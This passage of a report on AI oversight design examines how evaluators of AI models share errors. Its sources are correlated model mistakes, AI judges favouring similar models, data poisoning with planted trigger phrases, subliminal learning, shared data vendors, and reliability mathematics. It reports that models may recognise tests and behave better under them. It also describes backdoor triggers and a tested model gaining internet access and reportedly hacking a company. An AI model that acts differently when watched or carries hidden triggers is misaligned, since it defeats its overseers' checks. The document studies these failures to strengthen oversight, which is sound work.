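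Evaluators and officials also borrow one another's measurements. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, uses METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete to illustrate how quickly AI agents are improving. This is normal because such measurements are expensive. But in a registry where METR signed based on its own estimates and a state institute signed after reading them, both signatures would depend on the same measurement.

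Outsiders cannot see these dependencies. Reid and colleagues, writing about AI agents that several organisations run in one system, expect the organisations to use the same commercial providers and models. They point out that nobody can observe this unless the shared agreement requires disclosure. Each operator should therefore include its testing tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the list it discloses.

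### Evidence that comes from the audited company

Even operators with different tools may study the same material, because much of the evidence about an AI system exists only inside the company that built it. If the company leaves something out of what it shares, every operator misses it.

METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much the selection can matter. In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. METR then reviewed the part on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

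METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, and it put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

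If seven operators had assessed that monitoring from the public version, all of them would probably have rated it too highly, and each would have been reassured that the other six agreed. Having different owners, clouds and software would not have helped. METR avoided that mistake because it saw more, but it too depended on what Anthropic's staff had chosen to write down, and it had no records to check the internal report against.

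METR had far more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published on 5 November. It drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

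Other operators could not easily check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern that this information could help other developers move faster. The removal would still be a serious problem for a shared registry, because six operators that signed an entry based on the published assessment would be endorsing METR's judgment without independently checking it.

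METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to weigh it. A second assessment by different people would therefore be very useful. The simplest way to get one would be to give at least one more operator the same access, under the same duty of confidentiality, and have it record its conclusion before seeing METR's. Operators should also choose some of the records themselves. A company cannot easily prepare for an operator that picks 50 days of monitoring logs at random, as with the unannounced repeat readings in Gujarat, provided the company cannot alter the logs beforehand.

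### Models that recognise tests

The model under evaluation can cause every operator to make the same error. If it can tell that it is being tested and behaves better than in ordinary use, evaluators with entirely separate staff, tools and funding will all record the better behaviour. In the threshold conditions, e then includes every honest operator, so no threshold works.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Several clean results from similar tests are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The figure does not show that the results were wrong, because a model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic's own risk report lists as a limitation that models may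 recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

More evaluators running more tests of the same type would not solve this. Records of what the model does in ordinary use are better evidence, since the model has fewer signs there that it is being tested. But the developer keeps those records, so operators that rely on them alone depend again on what the company shows them. A registry could require both kinds of evidence for an entry about a model's behaviour and have different operators examine each. A false claim would then go undetected only if both the test results and the company's records supported it.

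## Checking for shared AI models and training pipelines

Operators increasingly use AI models to read logs, check calculations and draft findings. In the example registry, model M alone can mislead enough operators to get an unsound evaluation approved. Some of M's users could switch to a model from another developer, but how much that helps depends on how often models from different developers fail on the same cases.

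### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It did the same for 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University benchmark.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM questions have three wrong options each, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The actual pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picks.

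Sharing a developer raised the rate by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture raised it by another eight on Hugging Face, the only one of the two for which Kim and colleagues could identify architectures. But average models with neither in common coincided about 40% of the time on Hugging Face, so using models from different developers removes only a small part of the overlap.

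More accurate models also made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, two models from different developers that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 60% for two average models. The increase was smaller on Hugging Face, at about five percentage points. A designer who gives each operator a different developer's best model may therefore be choosing unusually similar models.

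Some pairs of models made such similar errors that they looked like one model. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other's language model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. This does not prove a common origin, but if two operators' models matched that closely, the designer should ask both suppliers why.

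### When everybody uses the same model

Researchers call heavy reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan predicted in 2021 that employers could end up with worse hires when they all screen job applicants with the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues tested such predictions by having 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions.

In one simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but the gap shows that 20 separate decisions can add little when the tools behind them give similar results. A registry could have the same problem with a sound evaluation that uses an unusual method. If every operator's model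 rates the method as unreliable, the evaluation can't go ahead, and appealing to another operator won't help.

In a second simulation, when all employers used the same model, they were least successful at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. They were most successful when they used the newest models from different companies. Those models were more alike than a random mix, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. Using different models therefore helps, but a designer can give up too much accuracy to make them more diverse.

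### AI judges that favour similar models

Kim and colleagues' measure does not show how often two models are wrong at the same time, because it starts from the cases where both are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a broader one called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

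A language model gives each option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to those probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.8 on average. Unrelated models would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.653, because they could both be right or both pick the same one of the three wrong options. If observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies.

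Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions were right, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and still did after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

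The likely reason is that a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In the example registry, M and N are not under evaluation, but one of them could be closely related to a model that is. The designer should therefore compare each review model with the evaluated model as well as with the other review models.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this pattern. The study covers multiple-choice tests, and they say it establishes a correlation, not a cause.

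### What newer models add

The models in those studies are now old, but the trend has continued. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better of two responses. The judges included frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

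| Pair of AI judges | Average correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| Two frontier models from the same provider | 0.40 |
| Two frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| Two open-weight models | 0.20 |
| One frontier model and one open-weight model | 0.07 |

Using models from different frontier providers did not make their errors independent on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

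Correlations this high remove most of the benefit the example registry would otherwise get from changing models. Suppose operators 1 and 2 replace M with L, a frontier model from another developer that, like M, overlooks a serious defect in one evaluation out of 200. If the models' errors were independent, both would fail on the same evaluation once in 40,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula in the first section gives 0.005² + 0.5 × 0.005 × 0.995 ≈ 0.0025, or once in 400. The switch would halve the rate at which both fail instead of cutting it by a factor of 200. Operators 3, 5 and 7 would still use M and, with N's two users, make five, so M and N need the same comparison.

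A less accurate model could be a better one to pair with M. Suppose L is a small open-weight model that misses a serious defect in one evaluation out of 20, ten times as often as M, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with M's. Both would then miss a serious defect in about one evaluation out of 750. However, a weak reviewer would probably also object to sound evaluations more often, which raises the risk of a stoppage. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for rare, serious defects in AI evaluations.

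Hossain and colleagues' own results are mixed on whether diversity improves a vote. On one set of comparisons, a panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges chose correctly 91.5% of the time, while a panel of just the GPT, Claude and Grok judges did so 93.3% of the time. On a second set, about safety, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% to the smaller panel's 68%.

A further problem with larger panels is that a designer who compares review models two at a time may underestimate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this with 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction. Voting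 cannot fix these cases, because no model has the right answer.

### From test questions to audits

These quiz results may be too pessimistic for audits. Test writers often include a tempting wrong option, which pulls models towards the same mistake. Some of the "errors" may also be faults in the answer key, especially where many models reject the official answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made the same grading errors, but its data could not show whether the cause was shared faults in the judges or unstated conventions among the human graders. An operator's staff can also check a model's findings, which nobody did in the tests.

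Another difference has the opposite effect. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they may choose different answers, and anyone comparing the answers can then see that at least one is wrong. Operators in a registry either sign an evaluation or refuse, so two operators that miss different defects in the same bad evaluation both sign it, and comparing their votes reveals no disagreement.

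Multiple-choice tests can also hide gaps in knowledge that models share, since a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it. When Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions without the answer options, the share of questions that every model got wrong was 12.7%, higher than with the options.

Models also share errors on tests that look more like audit work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), AI agents from six laboratories had to find answers buried in documents, a task close to an auditor's. At least four of the six failed on 47% of the questions that any of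 them got wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and the amount of overlap differed between the two scoring methods, but errors were positively correlated under both.

It seems reasonable to assume that review models from different developers share a substantial part of their errors until a test on real evaluations suggests otherwise. The exact figures from existing tests should not be applied here, because none of those tests involved a company trying to get a flawed report past its reviewers. Such a company could try its report on the leading public models first.

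### Web data and planted documents

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues established why rival developers' models make similar mistakes. One plausible cause is that developers train on much of the same material. They all use text from the public web, so a common mistake there can reach every model.

An attacker can also plant documents in training data to change a model's behaviour, which is called *data poisoning*. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for the largest models. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever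 a certain phrase appeared.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar attack.

The models were much smaller than those an operator would use today, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that any reader would notice. In a later test, Souly and colleagues got a model to comply with harmful requests when a phrase was present, but they did not try to make a model approve a flawed report. The result still matters to a registry. If the number of documents needed does not grow with the model, being large does not protect a model. Several developers could also collect the same planted pages, which could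 give M and N the same hidden fault. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

### Models that learn from other models

A model can also acquire faults from another model through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers often use distillation to make cheaper models, so models with different names can share an origin.

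A distilled model may share its teacher's general habits and blind spots without sharing every rare fault. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), student models picked up their teachers' behaviour on standard benchmarks, even from data that seemed unrelated to those benchmarks, but inherited little of a hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, not just its finished text, could inherit much more of the trigger.

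The strangest form of inheritance is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment:

1. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
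2. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining numbers.
4. They asked the new model for its favourite animal.

The new model often named the teacher's animal more than a control model trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers did. The effect was larger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, one model mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. In the panda case, a simple statistical test could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Cloud and colleagues had reported the effect for harmful tendencies as well as harmless preferences.

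Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in one model family, a weaker one in a second and almost none in a third. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and trains those instead of retraining the whole model. In their tests, the effect vanished with full retraining and usually faded when the model's instructions differed between training and testing.

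*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of that account. After the training settings were tuned separately for each method, the smallest LoRA additions passed on the trait most strongly. One student named the teacher's favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full retraining on the same data. Full retraining also passed on the trait when the dataset was far larger, so the effect varies in strength but does not depend on one unusual training method.

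Feng and colleagues also note that transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Transfer between different base models is weak, and researchers still debate what causes it. Two operators are therefore most exposed if they use customised versions of the same base model, perhaps under different brand names, and one version was trained on text the other generated. Training data can harm the model that learns from it even if every record passes a safety screening, as experiments in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) illustrate, so finding out which model generated a supplier's training data is a stronger check than reading the data.

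### Shared data vendors

Developers also buy training data from the same companies. One of them, Mercor, recruits experts to write and check AI training material. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach*. In late March 2026, Mercor disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems through a flaw linked to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and contractors filed five lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that knowledge from the breach later helped outsiders get into a restricted Anthropic model.

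The accounts report that data was stolen, not that anyone altered it. But an intruder who could copy the training data might also have been able to change it, and a single break-in would then have affected three rival developers. An operator that chose a Meta model to avoid relying on OpenAI would have had no way to see this shared risk. The chain goes one step further back, to LiteLLM. Contractors that run tests can also link rivals. A fault in one evaluation company's set-up mistakenly gave both a Meta and an Anthropic model internet access (Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

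Vendors also shape models without any break-in. In July 2025, a document from another vendor, Surge AI, became public. It told workers helping to train Anthropic's Claude which websites to rely on. It approved more than 120, including Harvard and the Mayo Clinic, and banned more than 50, including Stanford, Reddit and The New York Times. Copyright may have been the reason for the bans. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. It is not known whether Surge AI used similar lists for its other customers, but if a vendor did, its customers' models would learn what counts as a good source from the same few people.

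### Questions for the supplier of each review model

| Possible link | What to ask the supplier | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Which model and version did you start from? | Whether the two models give the same wrong answers almost every time |
| Distillation | Did you train on another model's output, and whose? | The same comparison, though a moderate overlap proves little |
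| Planted web documents | How do you screen public data, and for what? | Very little, because testers do not know the trigger |
| Same data vendors | Which companies wrote or graded your training data? | News reports, lawsuits and vendors' own customer lists |

Suppliers will leave many of these questions unanswered because developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. Operators may also not know which model they use, because they bought a review tool from a software company that does not name it. By default, the cause count treats unknown dependencies as shared. Applied strictly to training data, this rule would count almost all commercial models as a single cause. That is too crude for ranking arrangements, but it is a useful worst case for testing a registry.

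### When a second model does help

A second model still has some value. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer and a shared architecture add to the overlap, and Chen found slightly higher correlations within model families than between them. Using different developers is cheap and removes that part of the overlap. It also protects against failures unrelated to judgment, such as one developer's service going down or a government ordering it to withdraw a model.

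The test closest to an operator's work is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one AI model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model. This is a small study by one person, who could not confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were all unedited.

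Panels of models can also beat a single model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four developers solve each problem separately and used their most common answer to choose among 12 attempts by one model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this picked the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer among the 12 attempts. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

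Liu's explanation is that independently trained models tend to give different wrong answers, so the right answer gets the most votes. Voting works less well when the models share a misconception. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the science questions and 14% of a broad set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, but never on the competition problems. Voting also works less well on yes-or-no questions, because every model that errs gives the same wrong answer.

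A registry can recover some of the benefit by asking each operator to list the defects it found before seeing the others' lists, and having staff check every item before the vote. A single operator with a correct objection would then have a chance to change the result. Song's test similarly counted a defect as found if either reviewer reported it. In the Colombian law test, some model nearly always had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Checking false alarms takes time, so this approach suits safety judgments better than routine entries.

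The choice of a second model should also depend on its errors rather than its brand. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two most similar judges came from different families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and were more alike than two Qwen models of different sizes. The second check helped most when it paired a model reluctant to reach a verdict with one that reached verdicts readily. The study compared only six arrangements, so its results are a reason to test candidate models rather than a rule for choosing them.

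### Checks that do not rely on a model

Even a very different model may have no basis for a judgment. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a second developer's model to review computer code reduces shared error, but that without a written statement of what the code should do, the model can only compare code with code. An operator also needs a written statement of what to check. If the registry states in advance which tests an evaluation must include, how many attempts the model gets and what score counts as a failure, a simple program can check those points. The program can have bugs, but it doesn't share the models' training.

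The other alternative is to use human reviewers. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with different training histories, and treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar case as a warning sign. The reason for mixing them is that one reviewer with nothing in common with the system it checks can be worth more than any number of reviewers that share a fault with it (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026)). Similarly, the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent judges.

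Human reviewers make mistakes too, and some evidence is too hard for anyone to assess. Reviewers also lose their independence if they start from an AI model's summary, because they may never notice a defect that the summary leaves out. An operator that wants to count as a human check should have its staff read at least a sample of the original logs before they see any model's findings.

The cause count shows how many operators in the example registry would need to be able to reach a verdict without AI. If models M and N failed separately, one would be enough. With only the university, operator 5, reviewing evaluations without AI, M would reach four operators, one short of the threshold. In the worst case, where all commercial models count as one cause, M and N together would still reach six operators, and keeping that cause below five signatures would take three operators that can reach a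 verdict without AI. Their reviews would be slower and more expensive, and since three absent operators can stop the registry, a backlog at those three would hold up every entry.

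## Estimating how many independent judgments remain

A cause count of two means that two things must go wrong before the registry accepts an unsound evaluation, but it doesn't show how often both will. To estimate that, a designer must know how often operators misjudge the same evaluation. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams each write their own version.

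### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone from the same specification, which an earlier project had cleared of ambiguities. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated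 cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. At least five failed together in 119 cases, compared with practically none expected if failures were independent.

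Similar training does not explain this well, because programs from the two universities also failed together. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of the two angles.

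Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, that students had written them for a class, that 200 tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

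Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because programs often failed on the same input through faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA papers did not report how often their programs failed together. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence. This seems to answer the critics on whether independence holds. The size of the effect is less certain, since all of these experiments used students and fairly short programs.

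Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs. A designer can therefore expect additional operators to help, but can't calculate how much by multiplying their error rates.

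The question matters in practice again because AI models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions written from one specification. An operator that has a model write a second version of its checking software should expect the two versions to share faults, even if different models wrote them.

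### Some evaluations are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs written independently can still fail together. In their example, two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time overall. But both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of tosses, compared with 25% for independent coins.

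Evaluations vary in difficulty in the same way. Let θ be the probability that an operator, picked at random from all those that might have joined the registry, misjudges a particular evaluation. If *p* is the average of θ over all evaluations, then

P(two operators both wrong) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between evaluations. It is zero only if every evaluation is equally hard, so in practice operators will nearly always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

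The effect can be large. Suppose nine in ten unsound evaluations have an obvious defect, which each operator misses 5% of the time, and one in ten has a subtle defect, which each misses 55% of the time. Each operator then misses 10% of defects overall. Two operators both miss a defect in 3.25% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, and at least five of seven miss it in about 3.2%, compared with 0.018%. The operators in this example share no owner, cloud provider or AI model, so even if a thorough search finds no shared causes, the designer still can't assume independence.

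Hard cases also limit how much adding operators helps. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding software versions makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half of all possible programming teams would get wrong. A registry that requires two-thirds of its operators to sign has the same problem with evaluations that more than two-thirds of possible operators would misjudge.

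### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from the same population and are free to work as they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, and p_A and p_B are their averages, then

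P(both wrong) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to do poorly on the same inputs and negative if each does well where the other does poorly. With a negative covariance, they fail together even less often than independent teams would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion with a model that came from hardware.

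Suppose half of all unsound evaluations contain a scoring error and half leave out unfavourable results. Operators that rerun the tests miss 2% of the scoring errors and 18% of the omissions. Operators that read the developer's internal logs miss 18% of the scoring errors and 2% of the omissions. Each operator therefore misses 10% of the defects overall. Two operators that rerun the tests both miss a defect in 1.64% of cases. For one operator of each kind, the figure is 0.36%, and under independence it would be 1%.

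This is a good reason to assign methods to operators instead of hoping that they will choose different ones. How to divide the methods among seven operators is less clear. Littlewood and Miller found a best allocation for some systems that need only one working version. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple best allocation without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice. A five-of-seven registry is closer to the voting case.

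Keeping teams apart can also make shared mistakes harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Airbus used separately written software in some of its aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing expected the separation to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Operators forbidden to talk to one another could similarly all misread the same ambiguous rule.

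### The effective number of independent votes

The *effective number of independent votes* expresses correlation as a number of judges. Suppose *n* judges each err with probability *p*, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The share of judges who err on a given case varies around *p* with variance

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent judges, the part in square brackets is 1. Setting the whole expression equal to the variance for n_eff independent judges, p(1 − p)/n_eff, gives

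n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when ρ = 0 and as one when ρ = 1. As *n* grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of judges counts as more than two independent ones.

Kohli applied this formula to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of three test sets. In two sets, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. For each question, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

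On the main set, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were worth 1.96. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

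Kohli tried to improve how the votes were counted by giving accurate judges more weight and by using a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, because a third of the questions were the ones people disagreed on most. But questions that people found hard explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main analysis. If difficulty caused the rest, the questions were hard for AI models but not for people, which is another reason to include human reviewers.

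A larger panel did beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models from different families checked product descriptions in four languages, for instance judging whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judges, and their majority matched the final labels 95.0% of the time.

| Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
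|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 9 | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | about 2.6 | 95.0% | Below the panel |

The 95.0% is partly circular, as Scarinci and colleagues acknowledge. For 89% of the products, the majority of judges agreed with the label that the data generator had assigned, and the researchers accepted that label without asking an expert. A judge that rightly disagreed would have counted as wrong, so the comparison favours the panel. The bias is probably modest, because an expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 3% of them, and none of the 100 on which all the judges had agreed.

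The effective number was similar in all four rows, but the panel gained in one and lost in two. These results are compatible because whether a vote beats its best member also depends on how much better that member is than the others. Two effective votes are also not equivalent to "two operators" in the threshold conditions, because the formula describes how much the share of wrong judges varies, not the probability that five of seven are wrong.

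### The beta factor and the shared-shock model

Reliability engineers estimate that probability with a different method, one they developed for machines with spare parts. It uses the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If a pump fails ten times in a thousand starts, and two of those failures come from power cuts that also stop the spare pump, beta is 0.2.

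Ghanem and Al-Bander (September 2026) apply this to auditors in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. In their model, a shared cause makes every auditor miss a defect with probability γ, which engineers call a common shock. If there is no shock, each auditor misses the defect independently with probability *q*. Then

p = γ + (1 − γ)q and β = γ/p

where *p* is the probability that a given auditor misses the defect. The probability that all of *k* auditors miss it is

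γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As *k* grows, the second term vanishes and γ remains. This is the same kind of floor that copies of one AI model leave.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then estimate γ from the panel of nine judges in three steps.

1. Two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44.
2. If each auditor misses 10% of defects, two auditors both miss a defect with probability 0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.049.
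3. The model produces both of these figures, 0.1 and 0.049, only if γ is about 0.046 and *q* about 0.056.

Beta is therefore about 0.46, so nearly half of each auditor's misses come from the shared cause. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives an expected range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for beta between computer systems of different design. With the panel's exact average correlation of 0.391 instead of 0.44, γ would be about 0.042.

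### The seven-operator registry

Suppose each of the seven operators wrongly signs one unsound evaluation in ten. If their errors are independent, the probability that five or more sign the same unsound evaluation is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

or 0.018%, about one unsound evaluation in 5,700. Now suppose a shared cause accounts for 4.6 of those ten percentage points and misleads all seven operators at once. The registry then accepts about 4.6% of unsound evaluations, or one in 22. Each operator is exactly as accurate as before.

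A shared cause may affect only some of the operators. In the next table, every operator's error rate is still 10%, and the operators share no other source of error.

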